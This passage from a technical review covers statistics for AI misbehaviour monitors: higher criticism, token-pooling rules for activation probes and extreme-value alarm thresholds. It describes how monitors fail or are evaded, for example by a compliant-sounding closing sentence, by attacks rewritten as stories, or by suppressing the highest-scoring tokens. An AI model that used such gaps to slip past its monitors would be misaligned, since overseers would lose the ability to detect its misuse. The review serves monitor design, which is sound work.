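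The same breakdown makes higher criticism (HC) erratic at the smallest p-values. In 1% of clean samples, the smallest p-value is below 1/(100n), which alone pushes HC to about 10. In simulations for their 2015 review, Donoho and Jin found that the alarm level for HC is about 4.75 for a 5% false alarm rate, 10 for 1% and 30 for 0.1%. These levels hardly change between 1,000 and 125,000 scores. Donoho and Jin often recommend a version called HC⁺, which skips p-values of 1/n or less. Its alarm levels are lower, at about 3.3, 4.0 and 5.0 for the same three rates.

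A single dangerous interaction can add at most 1 to HC⁺, however extreme its score, because HC⁺ uses only levels where the expected count is at least 1. This is a drawback when catastrophes are very rare, so a developer who uses HC⁺ should also test the maximum score and divide the permitted false alarms between the two tests.

### The detection boundary

Donoho and Jin's theory describes how rare and how weak an effect can be before no test can detect it. It takes the mixture (1 − ε)F + εG, with F a standard normal distribution and G the same curve shifted up by μ, and expresses ε and μ in terms of the number of scores n:

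ε = n^(−β), μ = √(2r ln n).

A larger β means a rarer effect, and a larger r means a stronger one. In a million scores, β = ½ corresponds to 1,000 dangerous ones, β = ¾ to about 32, and β = 1 to a single one. When r = 1, μ = √(2 ln n) = 5.26, roughly the highest score among a million harmless interactions.

The detection boundary is the value of r that separates the possible from the impossible:

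- ρ(β) = β − ½ for ½ < β ≤ ¾
- ρ(β) = (1 − √(1 − β))² for ¾ < β < 1

The likelihood ratio test compares how probable the data are under the two hypotheses. As n grows, its error rate approaches zero above the boundary, while every test becomes no better than guessing below it. The likelihood ratio test requires the developer to know ε and μ. Donoho and Jin proved that higher criticism and Berk–Jones both succeed everywhere above the boundary without these values.

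Sums fail whenever β exceeds ½. The z-score of the mean, √n·εμ, equals n^(½−β)μ, which shrinks towards zero as n grows because μ grows only as √(ln n). Fisher's method, which combines tests by adding up −2 ln p over all the p-values, gives more weight to small p-values but has the same problem. In case A, the 100 raised scores add about 2,900 to Fisher's sum, whose standard deviation is 2,000.

A count above a well-chosen threshold t can do better. If we ignore slowly changing factors, the share of harmless scores above t is e^(−t²/2), and for t above μ the share of dangerous scores is e^(−(t−μ)²/2). The expected z-score of the count is therefore about

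nε e^(−(t−μ)²/2) / √(n e^(−t²/2)) = √n ε e^(t²/4 − (t−μ)²/2).

The exponent is largest at t = 2μ, even though the dangerous scores are most common around μ. Raising the threshold from μ to 2μ discards most of the dangerous scores, but it reduces the noise from harmless ones by a larger factor. At t = 2μ the exponent equals μ²/2, and e^(μ²/2) = n^r, so the z-score is about n^(½−β+r). It grows with n only if r is above β − ½, which is the first part of the boundary.

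When r exceeds ¼, 2μ lies above √(2 ln n), where there are almost no harmless scores to exclude. The best threshold is then near √(2 ln n), and detection depends on whether any dangerous score exceeds the highest harmless one. The highest of the n^(1−β) dangerous scores lies about √(2(1 − β) ln n) above μ. It exceeds √(2 ln n) when √r + √(1 − β) > 1, which rearranges to the second part of the boundary.

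The maximum needs that second condition to hold at every β. For β of ¾ or more, no test can do better. For smaller β, the maximum needs a stronger effect than higher criticism does, because the evidence lies in many moderately high scores, none of which stands out. Donoho and Jin show that the same limit applies to methods that control the false discovery rate, the expected share of harmless items among those flagged. These methods have to pick out individual items.

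### What the boundary means for a million scores

The table applies the theory to n = 1,000,000. The boundary columns describe the limit as n grows, while the last column is a direct calculation for a million scores with a false alarm rate of 5%.

| Dangerous share | Number | Boundary for higher criticism | Boundary for the maximum | Shift at which the maximum has 90% power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
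| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 1.54 | 2.5 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 2.15 | 2.22 | 3.3 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 3.11 | 3.11 | 4.5 |
| 1 in a million | 1 | 5.26 | 5.26 | 6.6 |

The boundary values are rough and considerably too optimistic for a real monitor. With 100 dangerous scores shifted by 2.15, a threshold at 2μ would catch fewer than two of them and about nine harmless ones. That is an excess of half a standard deviation. At this rate, the two tests' theoretical boundaries differ by only 0.07, and in practice HC⁺ also needs a shift of roughly 3.3 for 90% power.

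Higher criticism has a real advantage when the behaviour is less rare. It was the test that succeeded in Donoho and Jin's simulations described earlier, with a rate of 1 in 1,000 and a shift of 2, where the maximum would raise an alarm only about 40% of the time. In that example the theory puts the best threshold at 4, but for a million scores the best one is about 3.4, where z is 4.4, compared with 4.0 at a threshold of 4 and 3.2 at a threshold of 2. Reading every interaction that scored above 3.4 would turn up about 81 dangerous ones and 337 harmless ones, so the threshold at which higher criticism peaks is also a sensible place for reviewers to start.

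Convergence to the theoretical limit can be extremely slow. Donoho and Jin calculated the expected z-score at the best threshold for β = ½ and r = 0.05, a case that is detectable in theory. Even with 10 billion scores it was only 2.29, below the value of roughly 2.50 that HC reaches by chance alone. According to *Distributions and Statistical Power of Optimal Signal-Detection Methods In Finite Cases* (2017), the limiting formulas for the alarm level are also inaccurate, even for moderately large n, because the distribution of such statistics converges too slowly. Developers should therefore set alarm levels by simulation or exact calculation.

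### Scores that don't follow a normal curve

The case for the maximum depends heavily on the shape of the tail. Donoho and Jin show that if harmless scores follow a Laplace distribution, whose tails thin out as e^(−x), more slowly than those of a normal curve, higher criticism is still optimal but the maximum is suboptimal for every β between ½ and 1. For a million scores and a rate of 1 in 10,000, the boundary under their formulas is a shift of 4.6 for higher criticism and 9.2 for the maximum. The standard deviation is about 1.4, so the gap is more than three standard deviations. The best threshold also moves from 2μ to μ, because beyond μ the dangerous scores thin out as fast as the harmless ones, while the noise falls more slowly, in proportion to the square root of the expected number of harmless scores above the threshold.

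Dangerous scores are also unlikely to all shift by the same average amount, since some incidents will be much more blatant than others. Cai and Wu (2018), in *Optimal Detection For Sparse Mixtures*, derived the detection boundary for general distributions of harmless scores (F) and dangerous scores (G), under mild conditions. The boundary depends on the logarithm of the ratio between the two densities far out in the tail of F. They proved that when harmless scores are normally distributed, higher criticism reaches this boundary for a wide range of G, again without requiring G to be known.

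Variation among the dangerous scores makes them easier to detect. In one case that Cai and Wu cover, raising the standard deviation of the dangerous scores from 1 to 1.22 lowers the boundary at 1 in 10,000 from 2.15 to 1.54. When effects vary in size according to a fixed pattern, the boundary depends only on the largest effects, so the most blatant incidents determine whether the group is detectable. Variation in effect size also helps the maximum. In simulations of 50,000 scores, *Optimality of the max test for detecting sparse signals* (2020) drew the effect sizes from normal and heavier-tailed distributions and found the maximum about as powerful as higher criticism whenever β was above ½.

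### The need for accurate p-values

These tests assume that the developer knows F far into the tail. The usual way to get p-values without assuming a curve is to compare each new score with B scores from clean traffic and calculate

p = (1 + number of clean scores at least as high) / (1 + B).

With B clean scores, the p-value can never be smaller than 1/(B + 1). If B is 10,000, every new score higher than all the clean scores gets the same p-value, about 0.0001. Around 100 in a million harmless interactions would score that high. Resolving p-values near one in a million takes more than a million clean scores.

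Fitting a curve to the clean scores avoids this limit but introduces another error. Suppose harmless scores have a standard deviation of 1.05 but the developer assumes 1. A million harmless scores would then include about 70 above 4 instead of the expected 32, which gives a z of nearly 7 without any dangerous interactions. The same error has little effect near the centre of the distribution.

The p-value for a higher criticism score can depend heavily on how chance is modelled. In their review, Donoho and Jin applied higher criticism to the activity of 3,571 genes in two types of leukaemia and obtained HC = 6.1. The p-value for that result was about 0.00005 under a normal curve, but about 0.01, or 200 times larger, when they shuffled the data randomly to see what chance would produce.

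A shared reference set also makes the p-values depend on one another. If the set happens to contain few high scores, every new interaction looks more suspect than it should. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (2021) proves that the resulting positive correlation makes Fisher's method invalid when the new batch grows in proportion to the reference set. Standard higher criticism also assumes independent p-values, so simulations used to set its alarm level should draw a new reference set in each run.

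Arias-Castro and Wang (2013), in *Distribution-Free Tests for Sparse Heterogeneous Mixtures*, partly avoid the problem with a version of higher criticism that assumes only that F is symmetric about zero. The test checks whether there are more large positive values than large negative ones. Raw monitor scores are rarely symmetric, but a developer could run an old and a new model on the same prompts and subtract one score from the other. If the models behave alike, the differences are symmetric about zero whatever the shape of F.

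Each interaction produces thousands of activation values, but higher criticism needs one p-value per interaction, so the activations must first be summarised. Kotekal (2021) points out in *Statistical Limits of Sparse Mixture Detection* that people often choose this summary ad hoc, and that it may discard the information that matters. Kotekal extends the detection boundary to multivariate data and studies a form of higher criticism that attains it under certain conditions. But that test uses the ratio of the dangerous to the harmless density, so in general the developer must know both distributions.

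In practice, developers choose a summary and accept that it may lose information. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (2026), for example, reduces the activations of all layers to one Mahalanobis score, a distance that accounts for how much each direction normally varies. The method tests inputs individually, but a developer could convert the scores to p-values and pool them in a population test.

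### Uses on language models

The best-developed application to language models is watermark detection. A watermark is a hidden statistical signal that a provider adds to generated text by linking the choice of each token to secret pseudorandom numbers. Anyone with the key can compute a value for each token, and the distribution of those values for human-written text is known exactly, which removes the main difficulty with p-values. When a person edits watermarked text, some tokens lose the signal, and the text becomes a mixture of the kind described earlier, where ε is the share of tokens that still carry the signal.

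Li, Ruan and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Detection of Watermarks for Large Language Models Under Human Edits*, showed that existing detectors are fragile. For texts of 400 tokens, replacing 5% of the tokens with synonyms cut the detection rate from 87.8% to 64.7%, and replacing the 5% with the strongest signal cut it to 30.2%. They proved that the truncated goodness-of-fit test, a relative of higher criticism, reaches the optimal boundary for their watermark, and that sum-based detectors do not. Xie, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Debiasing Watermarks for Large Language Models via Maximal Coupling*, obtained a similar result for higher criticism with a different watermark, but in their experiments the sum was more robust than higher criticism, especially on short texts.

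*On the Empirical Power of Goodness-of-Fit Tests in Watermark Detection* (He, Shang and colleagues, 2025) compares eight tests on three watermarks. The table gives the percentage of watermarked texts that four kinds of test missed, averaged over three models, at a target false positive rate of 1%. The paper's version of the truncated test is equivalent to higher criticism without the very smallest p-values. The first three rows use a low temperature, which makes the model's output more predictable and repetitive.

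| Watermark and text | Best sum | Truncated higher criticism | Anderson–Darling | KS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gumbel-max, 400 tokens | 15.1 | 5.7 | 4.9 | 4.7 |
| SynthID, 400 tokens | 44.4 | 25.0 | 24.5 | 21.0 |
| Inverse transform, 200 tokens | 38.7 | 51.0 | 33.6 | 29.7 |
| SynthID, 300 tokens, strongest half of signals removed | 94.5 | 83.8 | 9.5 | 5.4 |

No test was best in every setting, but the bulk-weighted KS test did well in all of them. Many tokens in these texts carry some signal, so the change is far from rare. At low temperature, He and colleagues attribute part of the gain to repeated phrases. The last row simulates an editor who knows the secret key and overwrites the tokens with the highest values. Truncated higher criticism then misses most texts, while the KS test still detects the distorted shape of the whole distribution. A misbehaviour monitor could face the same problem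 if someone learned to suppress its highest scores.

No published study seems to apply higher criticism or Berk–Jones to the scores of a misbehaviour monitor. The closest work searches activations for groups of unusual values. *Identifying Audio Adversarial Examples via Anomalous Pattern Detection* (2020) used Berk–Jones on a speech recogniser to find recordings made to fool it, and *Pattern Detection in the Activation Space for Identifying Synthesized Content* (2021) compared Berk–Jones with higher criticism for spotting generated images.

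In *Weakly Supervised Detection of Hallucinations in LLM Activations*, Rateike, Cintas and colleagues (2023) came closer to monitoring a language model. They gave two older models, BERT and OPT, sets of 800 statements such as "Surrey is a city in Kenya", of which 10% were false. They computed a p-value for each activation by comparing it with activations from true statements, then searched for the combination of statements and activations with the largest higher criticism score.

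In the 20th layer of OPT, one version of the search flagged about 13% of the statements. It caught 61% of the false ones, and 45% of its flags were correct. A classifier trained on about 1,700 labelled false statements caught 74%, but only 33% of its flags were correct. On BERT, the flags were hardly more accurate than random picks. Rateike and colleagues searched only levels from 0.05 to 0.5, so a p-value of one in a million counted no more than one of 0.05. Because one statement in ten was false and the search did not use the far tail, the experiment gives little indication of how higher criticism would perform on a behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 interactions.

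## Combining the scores of many tokens into one

The population tests described so far need one score per interaction, but an activation probe with weights w gives each token j its own score, sⱼ = w·xⱼ. A pooling rule combines the scores of an interaction's n tokens into one monitor score. Choosing the rule is again a choice between bulk and tail, this time within each interaction, with the mean at one extreme and the maximum at the other. If pooling averages away the signal from a dangerous passage, no statistic computed later across interactions can recover it.

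### The common pooling rules

The last two columns of the table show each rule's result for two eight-token texts. In one text, a single token scores 4 and the others score 0. In the other text, two neighbouring tokens score 4.

| Rule | Score for the interaction | One token at 4 | Two tokens at 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | (1/n) Σⱼ sⱼ | 0.5 | 1 |
| Last token | sₙ | 0 | 0 |
| Maximum | maxⱼ sⱼ | 4 | 4 |
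| Exponential moving average, α = ½ | maxⱼ eⱼ, where e₀ = 0 and eⱼ = αsⱼ + (1 − α)eⱼ₋₁ | 2 | 3 |
| Softmax weighting, φ = 5 | Σⱼ aⱼsⱼ, where aⱼ = exp(sⱼ/φ) / Σₖ exp(sₖ/φ) | 1.0 | 1.7 |
| Attention weighting | Σⱼ aⱼ(v·xⱼ), where aⱼ = exp(q·xⱼ) / Σₖ exp(q·xₖ) | depends on q and v | depends on q and v |
| Maximum of rolling means, T = 2 | largest average of T consecutive scores | 2 | 4 |

Softmax weighting lies between the mean and the maximum. A very large φ gives every token the same weight, and a very small φ gives nearly all the weight to the highest score. Attention weighting uses two learned vectors, q to set how much each token counts and v to score it. The moving average and the rolling mean both smooth the scores over neighbouring tokens before taking a maximum, so a run of high-scoring tokens counts for more than an isolated one.

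Using only the last token can be reasonable because its activation can contain a summary of the whole text. In the language models discussed here, each token's activation depends on all the tokens before it.

### How length affects the mean and the maximum

Suppose harmless token scores are independent and follow a standard normal distribution, and a dangerous passage of 20 tokens raises each of its scores by 3. The passage raises the mean score of n tokens by 60/n. The standard deviation of that mean is 1/√n, so the shift is 60/√n standard deviations. This is 1.9 for 1,000 tokens but only 0.06 for a million.

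The maximum doesn't dilute the passage, but a longer text gives harmless tokens more chances to score high. The largest of n harmless scores grows like √(2 ln n). This formula gives about 3.7 for 1,000 tokens and 5.3 for a million, a little above the typical values of 3.2 and 4.8. The growth is slow, but the false positive rate at a fixed threshold rises quickly with length. About 32 in a million harmless tokens score above 4, so a threshold of 4 would flag 3% of harmless 1,000-token texts and practically all harmless million-token texts.

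A developer could avoid this by setting a separate threshold for each length. The table shows the power of each rule when its false positive rate is 1% at both lengths.

| Rule | Power, 1,000 tokens | Power, 1,000,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 33% | 1% |
| Maximum | 89% | 10% |
| Maximum of rolling means, T = 20 | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| Last token, passage at the end | 75% | 75% |
| Last token, passage elsewhere | 1% | 1% |

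The rolling mean does best because averaging 20 harmless tokens reduces their noise by a factor of √20, or about 4.5, while the passage still averages 3. That advantage depends on the window matching the length of the passage. If the evidence were instead one token out of a million, with its score raised by 8, the maximum would catch it 99% of the time. The mean of a 20-token window would rise by only 0.4, so the rolling mean would almost always miss it.

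In real text, neighbouring tokens have similar scores, so the maximum grows more slowly with text length. Harmless texts also differ in average score depending on topic and style, so the noise in the mean shrinks more slowly than 1/√n.

### Prompts of nearly a million tokens

Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested pooling rules on this problem, using probes that read the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Except in one comparison, they trained the probes only on short prompts and a few multi-turn conversations, 3,175 examples in all. They then tested the probes on several kinds of new data, including very long prompts. They made the long prompts by surrounding short requests with code from public repositories, placing the harmful requests at the start, at the end or just before the last repository. The harmless long prompts averaged more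 than 900,000 tokens.

The team trained each kind of probe from 100 random starting points and kept the version that did best on validation data. It chose the alarm threshold on the same data by minimising a weighted error,

Σᵢ wᵢeᵢ / Σᵢ wᵢ,

where eᵢ is the error rate on dataset i. The weight wᵢ was 5 for missed attacks, 50 for false positives on ordinary traffic, and 2 for false positives on harmless security questions that resemble attacks. Ordinary traffic got the largest weight because real attacks are very rare. The validation data contained no long prompts, so the thresholds suited short ones.

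| Probe | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Short harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean | 99.13% | 0.5% | 1.05% |
| Attention weighting | 87.88% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Linear, exponential moving average | 1.73% | 13.55% | 1.01% |
| Maximum, trained with attention weighting | 0.0% | 43.97% | 1.88% |
| Maximum of rolling attention-weighted means | 3.03% | 1.23% | 0.7% |
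| Attention weighting, long prompts in training | 1.34% | 1.17% | 0.6% |

The mean probe and the moving-average probe are both linear probes trained with the mean, and differ only in how they pool token scores at test time. Switching from the mean to the moving average cut the share of long attacks missed from 99.13% to 1.73%, but raised the false positive rate on long harmless prompts from 0.5% to 13.55%. The plain maximum caught every long attack, but flagged 43.97% of long harmless prompts, compared with only 1.88% of short ones.

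Attention weighting could in principle have picked out the harmful passage, but the relative weight each harmful token needs grows with prompt length. For 20 harmful tokens to receive half the total weight in a prompt of 1,000 tokens, each must count about 49 times as much as a harmless token, which requires a difference of 3.9 in q·xⱼ. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, each must count about 45,000 times as much, which requires a difference of 10.7. Training on short prompts puts little pressure on the probe to learn so large a difference.

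Kramár and colleagues chose the rolling probe for further experiments. It takes an attention-weighted average within each window of 10 tokens and then the maximum over all windows. It missed 3.03% of long attacks and flagged 1.23% of long harmless prompts (10 of 812, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.6% to 2.3%). They chose it after comparing test results, so both figures may be slightly optimistic. The differences between the best few designs were not statistically significant.

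The ranking also depends on the weights in the error metric. The attention probe had a lower overall weighted error than the moving-average probe (3.53% versus 8.63%), but it missed 88% of long attacks, while the moving-average probe missed under 2%. A developer who worried more about missing one catastrophic request than about raising many false alarms could reasonably prefer the moving-average probe. Kramár and colleagues first gave missed attacks a weight of 1 and later raised it to 5. With the weight of 1, the rolling design missed 9.96% of long attacks and flagged 0.37% of long harmless prompts.

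The selected probe solved the length problem but was still unreliable against other attacks. It missed 26.25% of multi-turn attacks and 42.46% of attacks that another model had rewritten as stories. The moving-average probe missed only 5.41% and 14.15%, respectively, but it flagged three-quarters of the harmless multi-turn conversations about security.

### Where the evidence sits

On shorter texts, pooling rules can rank in the opposite order. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) looked for conversations in which a mistake could cause serious harm, such as requests for medical advice. They trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B with synthetic examples and tested them on six outside datasets, whose texts were at most about 4,000 tokens long. Attention weighting, softmax weighting and the mean did best, and using only the last token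 consistently did poorly. The maximum score and the highest 40-token rolling mean came close to the best rules only on a set of medical dialogues.

McKenzie and colleagues suggest that the stakes of a conversation often depend on all of its tokens, whereas in the medical dialogues particular words may be enough to determine the label. Their examples support this. The attention probe classified a harmless question about collecting a food delivery through "emergency exit doors" as high-stakes, but no longer did so when they removed "emergency". Taking the maximum of the token scores is even more sensitive to a single misleading word.

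The attention probe also missed some short dangerous passages, since even learned weights can dilute the evidence in a text of a few dozen tokens. A request for instructions on harassing people scored lower when it followed a request for a holiday itinerary. In another prompt, the word "jammer" scored high, but most of the attention weight went to "research" and "purposes", so the probe classified the prompt as low-stakes.

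McKenzie and colleagues compared the rules mainly by AUROC, which is a poor measure of performance at a low false positive rate, and half of their test conversations were high-stakes. At a false positive rate of 1%, their best probe caught 43% of high-stakes conversations, while the best language model they used as a monitor caught 55%.

In an audit of systems that check text against written regulations, the last token came first. Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, gave Llama-3.2-1B a rule followed by a case, and built a probe from the difference between the average activations of compliant and violating cases. None of the texts was longer than 512 tokens. Averaged over 20 areas of regulation, the AUROC was:

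| Pooling | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Last token | 0.952 |
| Mean over response tokens | 0.932 |
| Maximum | 0.885 |
| Mean over all tokens | 0.853 |

Choosing the model's best layer on validation data inflates these figures. Even a random direction reaches about 0.71 this way, and in nine of the 20 areas the mean over all tokens did not clearly beat that level.

The last token did well here because every text ended with the case, which contained the evidence. When Sadhu and colleagues reordered the text to end with the rule, the AUROC fell to 0.668. Adding one compliant-sounding sentence at the end reversed the probe's verdict on 72.4% of the violations it had correctly flagged, while a sentence at the start stating the opposite verdict had almost no effect. Anyone who can control how a text ends could therefore hide a violation from this probe. The probe also did no better than chance on a benchmark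 of cases longer than its input limit.

The probe still had an AUROC of 0.955 after the rule was removed from the text, so it was detecting cases that sound like violations, regardless of what the rule required. The high AUROC therefore doesn't show that the probe checks compliance. Better pooling can't fix this, because the problem is what the token scores measure.

The location of the evidence may explain why McKenzie and colleagues disagree with Sadhu and colleagues, but so may their different models and methods. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) compared pooling rules on different behaviours in a single model, Llama-3.1-8B. For high-stakes conversations, the best mean-pooled probe had an AUROC of 0.774, and the last-token probes had about 0.69. For sycophancy, which here means agreeing with a user's false claim, a last-token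 probe did best, with an AUROC of 0.879, and the mean-pooled probes did worst.

The sycophantic and honest replies in this dataset shared a template and usually differed only in the final word, such as the name of a country. Bajwa and Poesio explain that averaging over the shared wording diluted this difference. The attention probe stayed close to the last-token probes, and in one example it put 38% of its weight on the word that echoed the user's claim. Bajwa and Poesio did not test the maximum, but the order of the mean and the last token reversed within one model, which makes the location of the evidence a convincing explanation.

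The best rule can differ even between closely related tasks. On text about environmental, social and governance issues, *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) found that the last token's score worked best for the environmental category, while the maximum score across tokens worked best for the other two.

### How training changes the ranking

Training conditions, as well as length and location, help explain the differences, because a probe learns weights that suit those conditions. When Kramár and colleagues included long prompts in training, the attention probe missed 1.34% of long attacks instead of 87.88%, but the cost of training rose 22-fold. The rolling probe achieved similar results after training only on short prompts. On public datasets where length did not change between training and testing, plain attention weighting did slightly better than rules based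 on a maximum.

Training also affects how many false alarms the maximum raises. A probe trained with the mean or attention weighting can give a harmless token a very high score with little penalty, since the other tokens offset it. If the maximum is used at test time, that one score can cause a false alarm. When Kramár and colleagues applied the same maximum to a probe trained with rolling windows, it flagged 1.85% of long harmless prompts instead of 43.97%, while missing 1.73% of long attacks. Learning to keep isolated harmless scores low may therefore matter as much as smoothing them at test time. But results for maximum-based probes varied widely between random starting points. One version trained with the maximum, with more attention heads (separate sets of q and v), flagged 82.14% of the harmless prompts.

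The maximum can also do worse than it needs to when a probe is applied to token positions it wasn't trained on. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) fitted probes on last tokens, then applied them to every token and took the highest score. The maximum did worse than the last token's score in all six comparisons, by up to 0.10 AUROC. The paper attributes the drop to applying a last-token direction to other tokens, and notes that a direction fitted on all tokens might do better.

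Some of the disagreement arises because "max pooling" refers to two different calculations. McKenzie and colleagues score each token and take the highest score. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) instead takes the largest value of each activation coordinate over all tokens, then scores the resulting vector. That vector can combine coordinates from many tokens, so it may not resemble any one token's activation.

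*Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026), a study of detecting false statements by language models, compared coordinate-wise maximum pooling with mean pooling in twelve settings. Maximum pooling of raw activations did worse than mean pooling in nine of them. When a small neural network first converted each token's activation into learned features, maximum pooling did better in all twelve. In one setting, this step raised the AUROC of maximum pooling from 0.880 to 0.937, while that of mean pooling hardly changed.

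Some newer monitors learn how to combine scores over time instead of using a fixed rule. The monitor in *Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (2026) recalculates a max-pooled score after each token of a model's reasoning and passes the full sequence to a second classifier. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) describes a recurrent probe with about 350,000 parameters. It updates a compact record of the conversation at each token, so its scores can reflect earlier messages. It doesn't need a preset window, but it could still fail on conversations much longer than those in its training data, as the attention probe did on Gemini.

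## Extreme value models for alarm thresholds and tail risk

When a monitor gives each interaction a single score, the developer must choose the alarm threshold. If the monitor should flag only one harmless interaction in a million, a sample of 10,000 harmless scores is too small to set the threshold directly, because it reaches only to about the 1-in-10,000 level. Extreme value theory, a branch of statistics, estimates the threshold by fitting a curve to the highest scores and extending it beyond the data. *Anomaly Detection in Streams with Extreme Value Theory* (Siffer, Fouque and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the problem with the North Sea flood of 1953, which killed more than 1,800 people in the Netherlands. Afterwards, scientists had to find a dike height that waves would exceed only with a very low probability.

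### From the highest scores to an alarm level

The older of the theory's two main methods, block maxima, splits the clean scores into blocks of m and keeps the highest score from each. Under mild conditions, whatever the distribution of the scores, the distribution of these maxima approaches

P(maximum ≤ z) ≈ exp(−[1 + ξ(z − μ)/s]^(−1/ξ)),

where μ sets the location, s the width, and ξ is the tail index. With blocks of 100, a maximum exceeds a very high level about 100 times as often as a single score does, so the one-in-a-million level is the level that one block maximum in 10,000 exceeds. Angell and colleagues use the same relation to estimate how risky the worst of n future queries will be.

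Peaks over threshold, the other method, keeps every score above a high threshold u and models how far each one exceeds u. *FourStat* (2026), a time-series anomaly detector, describes both methods as ways to set alarm levels, and *Bayesian Anomaly Detection Using Extreme Value Theory* (2019) calls peaks over threshold the more robust. It makes better use of the data than block maxima. If three of the highest scores fall in one block, block maxima discards two of them but keeps the maximum of a quiet block, which is hardly extreme.

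For a high enough u, the excesses approximately follow a generalised Pareto distribution:

P(S − u > y | S > u) ≈ (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ),

where S is a score and σ sets the scale of the excesses. When ξ = 0, the formula becomes e^(−y/σ), an exponential tail, in which each further step of σ divides the remaining share by 2.7. A negative ξ means that scores have an upper limit, at u + σ/|ξ|. With ξ = −0.2 and σ = 1, no score can exceed u + 5. A positive ξ gives a heavy tail that thins out like a power of y. With ξ = 0.2, doubling an already large excess makes it only about 32 times rarer. If ξ is 1 or more, the tail is so heavy that its mean is infinite.

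To get an alarm level, let ζ be the share of clean scores above u. A harmless score exceeds a higher level z with probability ζ(1 + ξ(z − u)/σ)^(−1/ξ). Setting this equal to the target probability q and solving for z gives

z = u + (σ/ξ)[(ζ/q)^ξ − 1],

or u + σ ln(ζ/q) when ξ = 0.

The formula is an approximation even with unlimited data. A normal distribution has ξ = 0 in the limit but approaches that limit slowly. For standard normal scores with u at the 99% quantile, 2.33, the mean excess is 0.34. An exponential tail with that mean puts the one-in-a-million level at 5.45, whereas the true level is 4.75. If dangerous scores average 5, as in case A, a threshold of 5.45 would catch 33% of them instead of 60%. A generalised Pareto curve that matches both the mean and the variance of the excesses has ξ = −0.09 and puts the level at 4.62. This is much closer to the true level, but harmless scores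 would exceed it 1.9 times in a million, nearly twice the intended rate.

### A threshold that updates itself

Siffer and colleagues built a detector called SPOT that applies this formula to a stream of values:

1. Take about 1,000 initial values and set u at their 98% quantile.
2. Fit ξ and σ to the excesses by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the values that make the observed excesses most probable. Then calculate the alarm level z for the chosen q.
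3. If a new value exceeds z, flag it and leave it out of the fit.
4. If it lies between u and z, add its excess to the stored ones, refit the curve and recalculate z.
5. If it lies below u, only increase the count of values seen.

The detector stores only about 2% of the values and can process more than 1,000 a second. A variant, DSPOT, first subtracts the average of recent unflagged values, so the threshold follows a drifting stream.

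The first threshold is rough, because 1,000 values leave only 20 excesses. On simulated normal data with a target of 1 in 1,000, the average error in the threshold fell to the same low level as more values arrived, for initial batches of 300 to 5,000 values. The team also tested SPOT on recorded internet traffic, using it to find network scans in windows of 50 milliseconds. With a target of 1 in 10,000, it caught 86% of the attack traffic with a false positive rate just under 4%. These two figures don't conflict, because the target q applied to windows and the false positive rate applied to the individual connections inside them. This also means that q was not the share of harmless connections that would be flagged.

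SPOT assumes that values are independent and come from one stable, unimodal distribution. The initial batch has no labels, so in a misbehaviour monitor any dangerous interactions in it would raise the threshold. If the first threshold is too low, the detector excludes the harmless scores above it from the fit, even though including them would correct the threshold. DSPOT adapts to gradual degradation as readily as to harmless drift, so it would need a separate test on the mean. In a trial on satellite measurements, its upper threshold stayed too high after the signal changed, because the fit included every earlier peak. Siffer and colleagues suggest keeping only the most recent peaks.

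Later detectors add safeguards. *Structure-Aware Unsupervised Anomaly Detection for Spacecraft Telemetry with Adaptive EVT Thresholding* (2026) requires at least 30 excesses for a fit and limits each change in the threshold to 5%. Such a cap would slow the threshold's response to one unusual batch of AI traffic, but a steady drift in the traffic could still shift it.

### How far the data support the extrapolation

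A small error in ξ can greatly change an alarm threshold set far into the tail. The table uses ζ = 0.01, σ = 1 and a target false positive rate of one in a million. Its last column gives the actual false positive rate if the developer assumes ξ = 0 and sets the threshold at u + 9.2.

| True ξ | Correct alarm level | False positives per million at u + 9.2 |
|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | u + 4.2 | 0 |
| 0 | u + 9.2 | 1 |
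| 0.2 | u + 26.5 | 54 |

When ξ is above −½, the standard error of its maximum-likelihood estimate is about (1 + ξ)/√k, where k is the number of exceedances. With 10,000 clean scores and ζ = 0.01, k is 100 and the standard error is about 0.1, so an estimate of 0 has a 95% interval from −0.2 to 0.2. This sample is therefore too small to distinguish the three rows. Reducing the standard error to 0.02 would take 2,500 exceedances, or 250,000 clean scores, and the alarm level would still range from u + 7.7 to u + 11.1.

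Shorter extrapolations are much safer. For a target of 1 in 1,000, the same three values of ξ give u + 1.8, u + 2.3 and u + 2.9. The published checks mostly cover this easier range. *Dimension-Calibrated Unexplained Mass* (2026), which presents a drift statistic for data streams, tests its fitted thresholds at false alarm rates of 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000. It notes that the method could in principle reach rates below 1/N, where N is the number of clean scores, but does not test this. The spacecraft detector models the top 2% of scores to find the level that 1% of scores exceed, and a simple quantile would do this nearly as well.

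A lower threshold u leaves more exceedances, which makes the fit less noisy, but the generalised Pareto approximation may not hold that close to the bulk. *Accuracy estimation of neural networks by extreme value theory* (2025) suggests that the top 1% is often a reasonable choice. It also warns that standard estimators often return a positive ξ for errors that have a finite upper limit, where ξ should be negative. The same could happen with any monitor whose scores can't exceed 1.

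Dependence between scores makes the estimate less certain than the number of exceedances suggests. *DANTE* (2026), a method for analysing disturbances in gravitational-wave detectors, fitted a tail to 36,941 exceedances that came from reusing the same data segments in many pairs. The standard formula gave an error of 0.0044 for ξ, but the paper puts the effective sample size at about 608 and calls that error a strict lower bound. If the exceedances carry only as much information as 608 independent ones, the true error is nearly eight times as large. Many prompts from one customer would inflate a monitor's sample in the same way.

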